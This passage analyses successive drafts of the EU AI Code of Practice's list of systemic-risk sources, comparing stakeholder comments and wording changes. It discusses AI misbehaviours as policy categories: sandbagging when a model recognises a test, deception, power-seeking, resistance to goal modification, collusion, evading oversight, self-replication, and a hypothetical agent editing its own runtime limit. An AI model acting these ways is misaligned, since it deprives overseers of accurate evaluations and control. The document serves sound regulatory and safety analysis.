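Some of what the critics found missing from 6.1 was already in 6.3. Hugging Face expected the worst harms to come from "immature or inappropriate commercial deployment", for example when a public authority relies on a model that is not good enough to decide on benefits. The chairs had listed technology readiness, confabulation and a lack of reliability as sources, which together describe that case fairly well. They had also listed bias. But privacy had no counterpart among the sources. CDT Europe cited research finding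 that models memorise and repeat personal data, and do so more as their capacity grows. That is a propensity in the sense of 6.3.2, but CDT Europe asked for privacy to be added only to the risks.

Automated AI research was the only item on which respondents disagreed about which category it belonged in. Hugging Face wrote that it was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and at best a risk factor, which is another name for a source, but did not explicitly ask the chairs to move it to 6.3. ACM Europe TPC wanted it removed from 6.1 because faster AI development, in its view, should not count as bad for European science. On that view, the item would not belong among the sources either. Brundage and Ball wanted to keep it as a risk. They conceded that models already helped with AI research, for example by writing code and producing training data, and proposed measuring how much a new model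 added to what available models could do.

Hugging Face's position best fits the chairs' definition of a source. ACM Europe TPC's argument shows that research can be valuable, but most of the capabilities in 6.3.1 can be valuable too.

### Whether "dangerous" prejudges the assessment

Hugging Face mentioned the word "dangerous" in passing while criticising the list of risks. It wrote that three of the six entries depended on malicious users exploiting capabilities "sometimes described as 'dangerous' (rather than 'high-impact')". The Act uses the term "high-impact". For examples of high-impact capabilities, the company pointed to systems that sellers market as able to write secure code for critical systems, or to summarise a person's history well enough to assign unemployment benefits.

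The two words draw attention to different failures. A dangerous capability does harm because the model is good at something an attacker wants, whereas in Hugging Face's examples the model does harm because it is worse than people believe. A provider that searched only for dangerous capabilities could miss the second problem.

Still, "high-impact" would have been a poor substitute in the heading. The Act's definition of the term does not depend on how a company markets its model, and this part of the Code covers a model only if it has high-impact capabilities or an equivalent impact. A heading of "high-impact model capabilities" would therefore not have helped a provider decide which of its model's abilities to examine.

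ACM Europe TPC's example makes a stronger case against the word "dangerous". The draft listed forecasting under "dangerous model capabilities" before anyone had tested a model, described its users or worked out how harm might follow. CDT Europe's comments on free expression support the same argument, though they concerned the list of risks. It noted that every political campaign tries to persuade, and that the analysis behind a vaccine can resemble the analysis behind a weapon. A provider that treats persuasion or biology as dangerous from the start may restrict legitimate uses as a precaution. CDT Europe asked the chairs to state that the beneficial uses they had acknowledged, directly under the "dangerous model capabilities" heading, include the protection of human rights, particularly free expression.

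None of the eight published comments defended the word "dangerous", although Brundage and Ball themselves wrote of companies building models with "increasingly dangerous capabilities". The best defence is that a label can start an assessment without deciding its result. A laboratory handles an unknown blood sample as infectious until a test comes back, but this precaution is not a diagnosis. Similarly, after the first draft labelled a capability dangerous, a provider still had to find a pathway to harm, choose an indicator and assign a tier. A strong word also helps engineers see which few capabilities deserve their time, which matters if, as Brundage and Ball feared, a broad list spreads attention too thinly.

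This defence works for offensive hacking or help with nerve agents, where caution is sensible before any test, but not for planning and adaptability, which are ordinary features of a useful general-purpose model. The laboratory also removes its label when the test is negative, whereas the chairs described no step at which a capability would stop being classed as dangerous. Deleting the adjective would remove the prejudgement but leave forecasting on the list without a criterion. ACM Europe TPC's request addressed the missing criterion, so it was more useful to a provider than a change of heading.

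In its published comments, ALLAI objected to the phrase "substantial systemic risk" elsewhere in the draft because the adjective implied that some systemic risks were not substantial. The word "dangerous" could similarly imply that the capabilities the chairs left off their list were not dangerous, but ALLAI did not raise this.

### Whether a provider can assess context it does not control

Respondents disagreed more sharply about context, meaning the products, users and institutions around a model. Hugging Face objected to an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". It argued that large-scale persuasion depended too much on context for anyone to usefully evaluate or reduce it in the model alone. It wanted assessments to run from choosing training data to the settings in which people use the model.

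ACM Europe TPC made nearly the opposite complaint. It said that much of the draft from Measure 6 onwards depended on how others deploy a model, although the Code was for providers. It recommended that the chairs limit the Code to the development and release of models. Failing that, it suggested extending the Code to deployment and bringing more companies that deploy models into the working groups.

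Brundage and Ball also wanted the taxonomy to focus on the model. They proposed defining systemic risks by characteristics that a developer can reasonably observe before deployment, and dropping any that only become measurable after long use. Otherwise, they argued, the first company to release a powerful model would have to take precautions against effects on "society as a whole", which it could not yet measure. A competitor with a similar model could then do less because the first release had gone well, even though it might have gone well only because of those precautions. Unlike Hugging Face, they counted persuasion among the risks that developers can measure in advance.

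None of these commenters discussed the third group of sources by name, but their proposals would have affected it differently. Hugging Face's approach would have made it the most important of the three. Under ACM Europe TPC's preferred option, items such as societal vulnerability and the number of end-users would have been hard to keep.

The objection that a provider cannot assess what it does not control has some merit. A company that publishes its model for free download may never learn who runs it or with which tools. Even a company that sells access cannot inspect every hospital or bank that its customers serve. If the Code required a full account of how and where its model is used, the provider would have to guess, and its report might look more reliable than it was.

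But providers can assess risks they don't control, just as an engineer designing a dam has to estimate the largest flood without controlling the rain. They also have little choice, since Article 55 of the Act covers systemic risks that may stem from the use of a model as well as from its development. The chairs had begun to answer the objection in the first draft, published by the EU AI Office. They recognised that the taxonomy generally concerned models, but that providers often have to consider how a model could be deployed in order to identify its risks. Under Sub-Measure 10.5, providers were to approximate real-world conditions by testing the model in a system representative of its intended and foreseeable use, and in one that reveals its "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". To assess cyber offence, for example, a provider could connect its own model to hacking tools and see what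 it could do.

Hugging Face praised this sub-measure, so it objected mainly to the list of risks that would come before such tests. It also proposed that independent researchers study how harm arises, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel, while developers supply information and apply the results.

Stand-ins work better for some sources than for others. A provider can learn a good deal about access to tools by reproducing it in its own laboratory, and it can estimate the number of users from sales or downloads. For societal vulnerability, it would have to rely on outside research of the kind that Hugging Face wanted. The chairs had put all of these in one list and asked providers to treat them alike, so a respondent could reasonably call the third group indispensable or unworkable, depending on which items they had in mind. ACM Europe TPC later reported that the second draft included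 eight of its twelve recommendations.

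## The second draft, December 2024: "dangerous" is removed

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first and nearly seven months before the final Code. In section 3.4, the chairs shortened the headings "Dangerous model capabilities" to "Model capabilities" and "Dangerous model propensities" to "Model propensities".

The second draft was twice as long as the first, according to Caroli's CSIS analysis, *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*. The chairs also moved the taxonomy into the commitments for models with systemic risk, where it became Commitment 3. It now had four parts: considerations for identifying systemic risks (3.1), five "selected systemic risks" (3.2), additional risks for consideration (3.3) and sources (3.4). The separate section on the nature of risks disappeared, along with its "origin" dimension, which had overlapped with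 the sources.

The chairs kept their definition of a risk source almost word for word, including the puzzling text in brackets about model theft. They cut only the alternative names, "factors of risks" and "drivers of risks". They also kept the statement that the taxonomy is not exhaustive, which CDT (2024) had asked them to keep.

### Model capabilities

| First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offensive, CBRN, and weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities | Adds "other" before "weapon" |
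| Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks | Unchanged |
| Self-replication, self-improvement, and ability to train other models | Last item becomes "ability to train and develop itself or other models" |
| Persuasion, manipulation, and deception | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising | Unchanged |
| Situational awareness | Self-reasoning |
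| None (a type of systemic risk in 6.1) | Automated AI research and development |

The added "other" is a useful correction. It implies that the chairs meant CBRN weapons, and not any knowledge of chemistry or biology.

The chairs explained self-reasoning as a model's ability to "reason about and modify the environment", including its own implementation. Suppose a model working as an agent on a company's server finds the file that limits how long it may run. Situational awareness covered only the model's understanding that the file governs its own operation, while self-reasoning also covered editing the file.

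It also covered the ability to recognise a test, which self-reasoning leaves out. A model that can tell a test from real use might perform badly on purpose, and its provider would then underestimate it. The chairs dealt with this problem in Measure 10.4 of the European Commission's second draft, where signatories commit to striving for test methods that minimise the risk of "strategic model underperformance", also known as sandbagging. But the list of sources no longer prompted providers to ask whether their model could recognise a test. The list had also become repetitive about models that change themselves, since it now included self-improvement, self-modification and a model's ability to train itself.

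The second draft removed deception from the list of capabilities but kept it among the propensities. The chairs may have considered the first entry a duplicate, but there was a case for keeping it, because someone could later retrain a truthful model that is able to deceive and use it for fraud. A later text listed deception as a capability again.

The chairs kept forecasting on the list without a criterion for when it matters, although ACM Europe TPC had asked for one. Instead, they added a general caveat. In the first draft, they had said only that many of the capabilities are also important for beneficial uses. In the second, they also said that showing these capabilities "does not necessarily mean that the model poses systemic risk". The provider of a model that predicts electricity demand well can therefore list forecasting as a capability without conceding that the model poses a systemic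 risk, but it still has to work out for itself when forecasting would pose one.

### Automated AI research, from risk to source

The first draft listed the automated use of models for AI research as one of six types of systemic risk. In the second, the chairs listed it as a capability in 3.4.1 instead, which left five selected risks. They also renamed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight" and mentioned automated research as an example under the new name.

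The change mainly affected what providers had to assess separately. Signatories had to set risk tiers for every systemic risk they identified, so automated research would have needed its own tiers if it were listed as a separate risk. Treating it as a source of risk raised the easier question of whether a model's research skill could lead to one of the listed risks. For example, a model might design its successor faster than staff could check the design, and the successor might then evade their oversight.

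The new classification fits the chairs' definition of a source better than the old one did. It is also consistent with Hugging Face's view that automated research was a risk factor at best. ACM Europe TPC got half of what it wanted, since automated research left the list of risks but stayed in the taxonomy. Brundage and Ball had wanted to keep it as a risk. The chairs did not explain the change, and they could have made it without this feedback, by applying their own definition.

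The second draft reduced the first draft's overlap between risks and sources but did not remove it. Under loss of human oversight, it gives as examples a tendency to "deceive", which is a propensity, and "automated AI research and development" capabilities. Both appear again as sources in 3.4.

### Model propensities

| First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent and/or values | "and" replaces "and/or" |
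| Tendency to deceive | Tendency to "deceive" |
| Bias | Discriminatory bias |
| Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" |
| Lack of reliability and security | Unchanged |
| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, and "power-seeking" | Unchanged |
| "Colluding" with other AI models/systems to do so | Drops "to do so" |
| None | Lawlessness |
| None | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems |

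The chairs had first defined propensities only as characteristics "beyond capabilities". They now added that propensities are "inclinations or tendencies" to show certain behaviours or patterns, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning. Most of the rewording follows from this. For example, "confabulation", which names an output, became a "tendency to 'hallucinate'", which names an inclination and uses a more familiar word. The quotation marks around "deceive" and "hallucinate" match those already around "power-seeking". The chairs did not apply the new definition to every item, since they kept lack of security, which is not an inclination.

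"Discriminatory bias" is narrower than "bias". Both terms cover a model that turns down more job applicants from one ethnic group, but only "bias" covers a model that gives every reader a slanted summary of an election. The new term matches the selected risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The chairs now described that risk as arising from "model propensities", whereas in the first draft they had not linked it to any group of sources.

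Changing "and/or" to "and" could in theory narrow the entry on misalignment too. Read literally, the new wording covers only a model that departs from both intent and values. It would exclude a model that writes a convincing letter for a swindler, because the model follows his intent, even though it departs from most people's values. The chairs almost certainly did not mean this, and the change looks like ordinary copy-editing.

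Lawlessness is the most original addition. The chairs defined it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of "similarly situated persons", or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. The definition refers to persons because the law does not impose duties on a model. A model that arranges a company's shipments and ignores customs rules that would bind a human clerk behaves lawlessly in this sense. None of the three respondents who had publicly asked for changes to the list of sources had proposed anything like it. It may have come from a confidential submission, a working group meeting or the chairs.

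The entry on collusion also covers mis-coordination, in which models fail to cooperate when they should. For example, two purchasing agents might bid against each other for the same medicine and drive up its price, though neither has a harmful aim. It is doubtful that mis-coordination is a propensity of either model, because it may appear only when the two interact.

### Model affordances and deployment context

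In the heading of the third group, "deployment context" replaced "socio-technical context". The chairs had already used the phrase "deployment contexts" in the first draft's drafting principles. Six of the twelve items stayed the same: release strategies, removable guardrails, exfiltration, user numbers, lack of explainability and technology readiness. The rest changed, and two items were new.

| First draft | Second draft |
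|---|---|
| Access to tools (including other models) | Adds computational power, and physical systems and infrastructure |
| Modalities | Adds text, images, audio and video as examples |
| Human oversight | Level of human oversight, with the model's degree of autonomy as an example |
| Offence-defence balance, including the number of bad actors | The "potential" number of bad actors |
| Societal vulnerability or adaptation | Societal and environmental vulnerability |
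| Feedback loops in the use of data, model, and inferences | Removed |
| None | Interactions with other AI models or systems |
| None | Model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures |

The additions to tool access are true affordances. A model connected to the controls of a water network can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. The AI Office's summer consultation form had listed computing power, but there it meant the computation used for training. The chairs' example, "increasing speed of operations", shows that they now meant the power available to a finished model. With ten times as many processors, an attacker could run many more copies of a model at once.

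The other additions fit the heading less well. Limitations and inadequacies are properties of the model, but the chairs still introduced the group as factors "beyond model capabilities and propensities". Listing them does fill a gap, because it covers models that perform worse than buyers believe, which Hugging Face had warned about. ALLAI had asked for environmental impact as a type of risk. However, the chairs' example of environmental vulnerability, "extensive resource exploitation", describes damage rather than a vulnerability.

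ALLAI's other proposal was to list model concentration as a source. The chairs instead put single points of failure "due to system-wide reliance on a small number of models" among the additional risks in 3.3, although this fits their definition of a source. In the same draft, they moved automated research from the risks to the sources.

The group's name was now narrower, but its list had grown from twelve items to thirteen. "Deployment context" suggests the products and customers around a model, which a provider can learn something about. The term poorly describes a society's vulnerability, yet that item remained. In 3.1, the chairs had introduced a test for risks that required a provider to be able to assess a risk meaningfully, even if in select cases it could not reduce it. They did not apply a similar test to the sources.

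A group of model providers objected to this in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is marked "confidential" but is available in the German parliament's lobby register. They wrote that 3.3 and 3.4 contained "several sociotechnical factors that are difficult to evaluate at the model level", and argued that such factors typically emerge once a model is part of a larger system. This describes deployment context fairly well, but it applies much less to CBRN capabilities or a tendency to deceive, which are also in 3.4 and which a provider can test in the model itself.

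### What signatories had to do with the list

Caroli noticed that the chairs had replaced "signatories will" with "signatories commit to" in most measures, and read this as stressing that the Code was voluntary. For the sources, however, the new phrase made the duty firmer. The first draft only stated an opinion, that signatories "consider" the listed items "particularly relevant". In the second, they "commit to considering" the items when they analyse risks under Commitment 8.

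The promise to consider these sources was not very demanding, since a provider could keep it by testing for a source over several months or by writing one sentence on why the source did not matter. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, a legal commentary, found it unclear how "commit to considering" the additional risks in 3.3 differed in effect from "commit to treating", the wording for the selected risks, and the same doubt applies to the sources.

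Measure 8.1 made the status of the list even less clear. Under it, signatories "will" use rigorous methods to identify the sources of each risk and the pathways to it, but "may consider" the sources in 3.4 when doing so. Signatories therefore committed to identifying sources, but using the chairs' list was a commitment in one place and an option in another. The providers relied on the softer wording when they asked the chairs to label 3.3 and 3.4 clearly as voluntary. The inconsistency was probably accidental, since the chairs said in their opening statement that they had spent their time mainly on refining individual provisions, "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together".

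Even if the chairs' list was optional, Article 55 of the Act would still have required a provider that ignored it to find its sources of risk another way. Under Commitment 10, signatories also promised to gather evidence on capabilities, propensities, affordances and deployment context. The corresponding measure in the first draft had named only capabilities, propensities and "other effects".

The larger change concerned tiers. In the first draft, a provider had to sort dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and other sources into "tiers of severity". The chairs replaced this with "risk tiers" in Measure 4.2, which apply to each systemic risk and not to each source. A provider whose model is good at finding flaws in software would now proceed as follows:

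1. It includes cyber offence among its risks, because the chairs had selected it for every signatory.
2. It describes tiers for cyber offence, with at least one at which the risk would be unacceptable.
3. It works out how the model could bring about a serious attack and which sources would contribute, such as the model's hacking skill and its access to tools.
4. It estimates the level of risk and compares the estimate with the tiers.
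5. It matches each tier with safeguards.

This solved several problems with the first draft. Providers no longer needed a tier for forecasting or for societal vulnerability, which they could hardly have measured. The new name also settled the chairs' question about whether "severity" was the right word.

The chairs still allowed providers to define tiers by capabilities, as well as by harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale of use or a combination. A company could write, for example, that the risk of cyber offence becomes unacceptable once its model can break into a well-defended network unaided. But the company would be choosing to set that capability threshold for one risk, and would not have to set one for every item on a list.

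### Explanations for the removal

The chairs ended Commitment 3 with a short note on their changes. They called the new considerations in 3.1 their main change, and wrote that they had also clarified that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves", though signatories should consider them in risk analysis. The note is the nearest thing to a stated reason for deleting "dangerous", but the chairs did not mention that word, the headings or the propensities in it.

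The note's idea that a capability is not a risk in itself explains much of the change, since calling a capability dangerous before any analysis claims too much. Under the old heading, the new caveat would also have said, strangely, that a model with dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. In the EU AI Office's first draft, "dangerous" appears five times, twice in the headings and three times in Sub-Measures 9.2 and 9.3, on mapping sources and sorting them into tiers. Those last three uses disappeared when the chairs rewrote that procedure around risks and no longer needed the word.

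The word still appears once in the draft, in Measure 10.11, where the chairs encourage signatories to run "scaling law experiments". In these, a developer measures how an ability grows across smaller models and extrapolates to larger ones, here to predict when future models might show "dangerous capabilities". In the first draft, the chairs had written only of scaling laws that predict "capability gains", so they or their colleagues added "dangerous" here while removing it elsewhere. They also wrote of "harmful capabilities" and "harmful propensities" in Measure 10.4 of the second draft.

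Judging by these passages, the chairs still believed that some capabilities are dangerous, but they no longer applied that label in advance to everything on a list that included planning and adaptability. This counts against the idea that they had decided to remove the word "dangerous" throughout, whether to please providers or on legal advice.

A second possible explanation is that the chairs were responding to submissions. ACM Europe TPC had asked when forecasting should count as dangerous, and Hugging Face had contrasted "dangerous" with "high-impact". Both comments reached the chairs before the second draft and are consistent with the deletion. But no respondent whose comments are public explicitly asked for the word to be removed. Such a request may well be in one of the confidential replies among the 354 submissions. Someone may also have made it orally, since the European Commission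 says the chairs presented their work to national experts on 27 November and 10 December and to members of the European Parliament on 11 December.

In most of their other notes, the chairs referred to respondents. For instance, they wrote that providers had "voiced concerns" about compulsory outside assessment, and said they had revised the commitment on public transparency "following provider feedback". Only four notes mention no respondents, and two of those cover the taxonomy and risk analysis, the parts from which "dangerous" disappeared. In the note on risk analysis, the chairs said their main aim was to bring the measures close to "existing standards in risk management". This suggests that they saw these changes as their own work, but it is not strong evidence, because they also said that feedback had informed the draft as a whole, and a one-paragraph note cannot credit every comment.

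Providers do not seem to have fought for the deletion either. The companies' position paper cited the narrower entry on manipulation and the removal of "misinformation" from the list of risks as improvements to the taxonomy, but did not mention the headings. Caroli did not include the headings among the draft's concessions to industry.

A third possibility is that the chairs wanted to stay closer to the language of the Act, whose own lists, in Recital 110 and Annex XIII, do not include the word "dangerous". This may explain why they found the word easy to give up, but it does not explain their other wording. They did not use the Act's term "high-impact capabilities" in the heading, and they replaced it in one recital of the Code. In the first draft, that recital eased the requirements for a new model with the same "high-impact capabilities" as models already in safe use, while the second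 draft refers to the same "capabilities and propensities". "Lawlessness" and "hallucinate" do not come from the Act's lists either.

Political pressure in early 2025 came too late to affect the headings, which had already changed in the December 2024 draft. In February, MediaLaws noted that the US Vice-President, JD Vance, had just criticised EU laws as too onerous for American companies, and that one expert working on the third draft expected growing pressure to dilute the AI Act.

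The chairs most likely removed "dangerous" while tidying their own scheme. This explains both headings, the passages lost from the old Measure 9, the new caveat and the transfer of automated research, and it is the only explanation for which the chairs left written evidence. Comments may still have prompted the tidying. The two drafts show when the word was removed and what replaced the procedure that had used it, but not who first suggested removing it.

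### The AI Office's notice about its guidelines

The AI Office inserted a notice at the top of Commitment 3. It said that systemic risk is a "fundamental notion" of the Act, and that all providers must interpret it in the same way, whether or not they sign the Code. For this reason, it wrote, some of the considerations in 3.1 and the lists of risks in 3.2 and 3.3 "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

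The reasoning is sound because the Code binds only those who sign it, so a definition of systemic risk found only there could lead signatories and non-signatories to interpret the same legal duty differently. The notice also meant that the chairs might lose control of the most disputed part of their taxonomy, because the Office writes its own guidelines.

The Office did not name section 3.4 among the parts that might move to its guidelines. It gave no reason, although the provisions it quoted from the Act refer to the sources of systemic risks as well as to their type and nature. Perhaps it saw the sources as an aid to risk analysis, on which providers could differ without disagreeing about what the law covers. If the Office had gone ahead with the move, signatories would have found the list of risks in its guidelines and the list of sources in the Code, and the chairs would have had to keep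 their list consistent with a document they did not write.

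## The third draft, March 2025, and the comments it drew

The AI Office had suggested that parts of the taxonomy might end up in its own guidelines, but the chairs kept the taxonomy in the Code. In the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, they moved it from Commitment 3 to Appendix 1. The AI Office still planned to publish guidance. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists topics for it such as who counts as a provider and how the exemption for open-source models works, but not the meaning of systemic risk.

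The sources became Appendix 1.4, under the headings "Model capabilities", "Model propensities" and "Model affordances and contextual factors". Only the last heading had changed, with "contextual factors" replacing "deployment context", and the chairs would change it again in July. They explained their work on the whole list in one sentence, writing that they had "refined" the section and added descriptions and examples where needed. They did not mention stakeholders there, although they credited them with changes to the risk tiers and to the procedure for identifying risks.

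The note does not mention that the chairs dropped their definition of a risk source, which had closely followed ISO 31000, and the definition's confusing example of model theft. None of the 33 glossary entries for this part of the draft defines a source, a capability, a propensity or an affordance. Instead, the chairs wrote that the listed items "are treated as potential sources of systemic risk". This wording treated all three groups the same way. In the earlier drafts, capabilities and propensities "may cause" systemic risk, while the factors in the third group only "may influence" it.

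### Capabilities: deception returns and tool use arrives

The chairs split up the combined entries of the second draft, so seven bullet points became thirteen numbered items.

| Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offensive, CBRN, and other weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities | Two items, one for offensive cyber capabilities and one for CBRN and "other such" weapon capabilities |
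| Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks | Autonomy and adaptive learning become separate items; scalability moves to the third group |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Capabilities to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising | "or" replaces "and" |
| Self-reasoning, including the ability to self-modify | Self-reasoning, including the ability to recognise an evaluation |
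| Self-replication, self-improvement, and ability to train and develop itself or other models | Capabilities to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify own implementation environment" |
| Automated AI research and development | Same, with "capabilities" added |
| None | Capability to evade human oversight |
| None (modalities were in the third group) | Capability to process multiple modalities |
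| None (access to tools was in the third group) | Capability to use tools, including "computer use" |
| None (access to physical systems was in the third group) | Capability to control physical systems |

The third draft reversed two changes made in December. It listed deception as a capability again, and it expanded self-reasoning to include a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated", which had disappeared along with situational awareness. The chairs' glossary defined deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". Its example, a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, connected deception to self-reasoning. The definition does not require any aim, so read literally it also covers a model that gives every user the same wrong date for an election, which most people would call a hallucination.

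The most useful change was to separate a model's ability to use tools from its access to them. A model may be very good at "computer use", which means operating programs through their screens and menus as a person does, without having a computer to operate. A company may also connect a model to a payment system that the model cannot use. A provider can test the ability before it has any customers, but access depends partly on what customers connect later. The chairs made the same distinction for physical systems.

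They moved modalities out of the third group, which makes sense because a model either can process images or it can't. They moved scalability into that group. The chairs' examples of scalability, such as rapid inference and running many copies in parallel, depend on the hardware as much as on the model.

The third draft dropped the ability to train other models from the list of sources, perhaps because automated AI research covers most of it. It added evading oversight, which the chairs had already used in the taxonomy as an example under loss of human oversight. It kept forecasting, still without the criterion that ACM Europe TPC had requested.

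The chairs also kept their caveat that many capabilities have beneficial uses and do not by themselves imply a systemic risk, but they now marked it as possible material for a recital, which might move it away from the list. They continued to leave "dangerous" out of the headings, although they still used "dangerous capabilities" in a note on forecasting.

### Propensities: discriminatory bias stays

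There were still nine propensities.

| Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent and values | "or" replaces "and" |
| Tendency to "deceive" | "Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g., to manipulate or deceive)" |
| Discriminatory bias | Same wording, now listed after the tendency to "hallucinate" |
| Tendency to "hallucinate" | Unchanged |
| Lack of reliability and security | Lack of performance reliability |
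| Lawlessness | Unchanged |
| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, and "power-seeking" | Only "harmful" resistance; "or" replaces "and" |
| "Colluding" with other AI models/systems | Unchanged |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems | Unchanged |

The word "or" restored the breadth that the entry on misalignment had in the first draft. The new entry on harmful use of capabilities closes a gap, because the earlier drafts had listed manipulation only as a capability. But the new entry is very broad. It could cover both lawlessness and collusion, so the chairs could have listed them as examples.

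Adding "harmful" to resistance was sensible, because a model that refuses a stranger's instruction to drop its safety rules is resisting goal modification, and its provider would want it to. The word has the same weakness as "dangerous" had, since a provider must decide what is harmful before the analysis begins. But this is less of a problem here, because "harmful" separates two kinds of behaviour instead of labelling a whole list.

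The chairs removed security from the entry on reliability, probably because a weakness that attackers exploit is not a propensity. They listed "lack of infrastructure security" in the third group.

### Affordances and contextual factors

The third group still had thirteen items, after the chairs removed three and added three.

| Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Access to tools, computational power, and physical systems and infrastructure | Tools now include other AI systems as well as models |
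| Modalities | Moved to capabilities |
| Release and distribution strategies | Unchanged |
| Level of human oversight | Unchanged |
| Potential to remove guardrails | "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" |
| Model exfiltration | "Vulnerability to model exfiltration" |
| Number of business users and end-users | Adds end-users of AI systems built on the model |
| Offence-defence balance, including the "willingness of bad actors" | "motivation of malicious actors" |
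| Societal and environmental vulnerability | Vulnerability of the "specific environment potentially affected by the model" |
| Lack of explainability or transparency | Adds "model" before "explainability" |
| Technology readiness | Removed |
| Interactions with other AI models or systems | Unchanged |
| Model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures | Removed |
| None (listed as a capability) | Scalability |
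| None | Lack of infrastructure security |
| None | Inadequate use of model |

The new wording fits a list of sources better because vulnerability to model theft, unlike theft itself, is a condition that a provider can look for beforehand. The entry on the surrounding environment also became easier to use. A provider cannot measure how vulnerable society is in general, but it can ask what would happen to a particular group, such as teenagers who use a companionship app.

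"Inadequate use of model" replaced two items. The chairs explained it as using a model for applications that "do not match its capabilities or propensities", as when a benefits office relies on a chatbot that cannot do the necessary arithmetic. The new item still covers much of Hugging Face's earlier concern about immature deployment, but it focuses on the user's choice rather than the model's defects. Even a provider that fully documents its model's limits can expect some customers to ignore them.

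"Contextual factors" is broader than "deployment context", so it better describes items such as the offence-defence balance. The chairs also added "specific model properties" in the line below the heading, so the group's description now covered a lack of explainability. But the same line described the context as the one in which a provider places the model on the market, which fits release strategies but is a poor description of criminals' motives.

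In their position paper on the second draft, the providers had complained that some sociotechnical factors were hard to evaluate at the model level. Moving modalities and separating out tool use partly addressed this complaint, though it may not have prompted the changes. However, the number of users, attackers' motives and the vulnerability of the environment remained.

### Where the sources entered the assessment

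In the second draft, signatories used the sources to analyse risks they had already identified, and the chairs contradicted themselves on whether using the list was a commitment or an option. The third draft settled this in Measure II.3.2, which is part of risk identification. For each risk it selects, a signatory "shall" write at least one systemic risk scenario, a hypothetical account of how the harm could occur. The scenario must include the pathways to the harm and the sources of the risk, "based on, at least," those in Appendix 1.4.

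A provider whose model is good at finding software flaws might describe a scenario in which a gang uses it to break into a hospital's network. The sources of risk would include the model's hacking skill, its ability to use tools, the tools available to it, guardrails the gang can remove, and the number of gangs with such plans. The provider would then gather evidence and estimate the risk under Commitment II.4, and compare that estimate with the limits it had set in advance under Commitment II.5.

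The words "at least" make the list a minimum, but leave unclear how much work it requires. On a strict reading, the provider must go through all 35 items for each scenario, which comes to 140 answers for four risks. On a lighter reading, the provider only has to draw on the list when looking for sources, and may skip irrelevant items. The lighter reading is more practical because a model's tendency to hallucinate, for example, has little relevance to most cyber-attack scenarios.

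Moving the taxonomy to an appendix did not weaken the list of sources. The list was no longer a commitment in itself, but a binding measure referred to it more firmly than before. The chairs wrote that they had specified how risk identification linked to the taxonomy because stakeholders had asked them to clarify the process. In Measure II.3.1, they also named Appendix 1.4 as one of the things a provider could consider when looking for further risks.

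Other parts of the draft also used the three groups. Under Measure II.4.2, a provider could reuse the analysis of an older, safe model for a new one derived from it, unless the provider had made changes likely to alter relevant capabilities, propensities or affordances. Connecting the new model to a company's internal network, for example, might rule out reuse. Signatories could also define risk tiers by propensities, although the chairs forgot to include them in the glossary's definition of a tier.

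### The compulsory list loses discrimination

Appendix 1.1 lists four "selected types of systemic risk" that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The December draft had called the last of these "loss of human oversight", but the chairs restored the older name because stakeholders had found it clearer. The December draft also had a fifth selected risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, which the third draft removed from the list.

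The chairs gave two reasons for leaving risks out, without naming discrimination. They had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought some of the omitted risks were serious but "better addressed" through the Act's rules on AI systems or other EU laws, including those on data protection and online platforms.

Discrimination moved to Appendix 1.2, which lists further risks that a signatory might select. This list follows the Act's definition of systemic risk and has three parts:

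- risks to public health, safety or public security, such as major accidents;
- risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented;
- risks to society as a whole, such as harm to the environment, financial stability or democratic processes.

Critics called these risks optional, which is nearly right. Under Measure II.3.1, a signatory "shall" also select any other risk that it can reasonably foresee the model posing and that is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the signatory itself judges whether these two conditions are met, considering the appendices only "as appropriate", so it can leave out a risk if it doubts that the second condition holds.

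Even a signatory that did select discrimination would have had less to do than before, because the chairs now required tiers only for the four selected types of risk rather than for every risk a signatory identified. They said respondents had found tiers unsuitable for some other risks.

Discriminatory bias still stayed among the propensities, as a possible source of the four compulsory risks. A source does not have to be specific to the most advanced models, and hallucination is not. Bias could matter for harmful manipulation, which the chairs described as including the exploitation of people "based on protected characteristics". But its most obvious result is unfair treatment, for example when a model ranks job applicants, and no compulsory risk covered that. So a provider could consider bias in every scenario, find it irrelevant, and never test how its model treats applicants.

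The chairs kept the older overlap between risks and sources. They described loss of control through capabilities and propensities such as self-replication, deception and resistance to goal modification, all of which Appendix 1.4 also lists. In the glossary, they defined "including" and other forms of the word as introducing a minimum. The description of loss of control begins "This includes", so a signatory assessing that risk had to cover every source the description names. For these items, the description of the risk was more demanding than the list of sources.

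### Requests that came before the change

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) reports that, after the second draft, Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for discrimination to become optional. The campaign group carried out the investigation with the German organisation LobbyControl, relying on confidential papers that the two companies had sent to member states.

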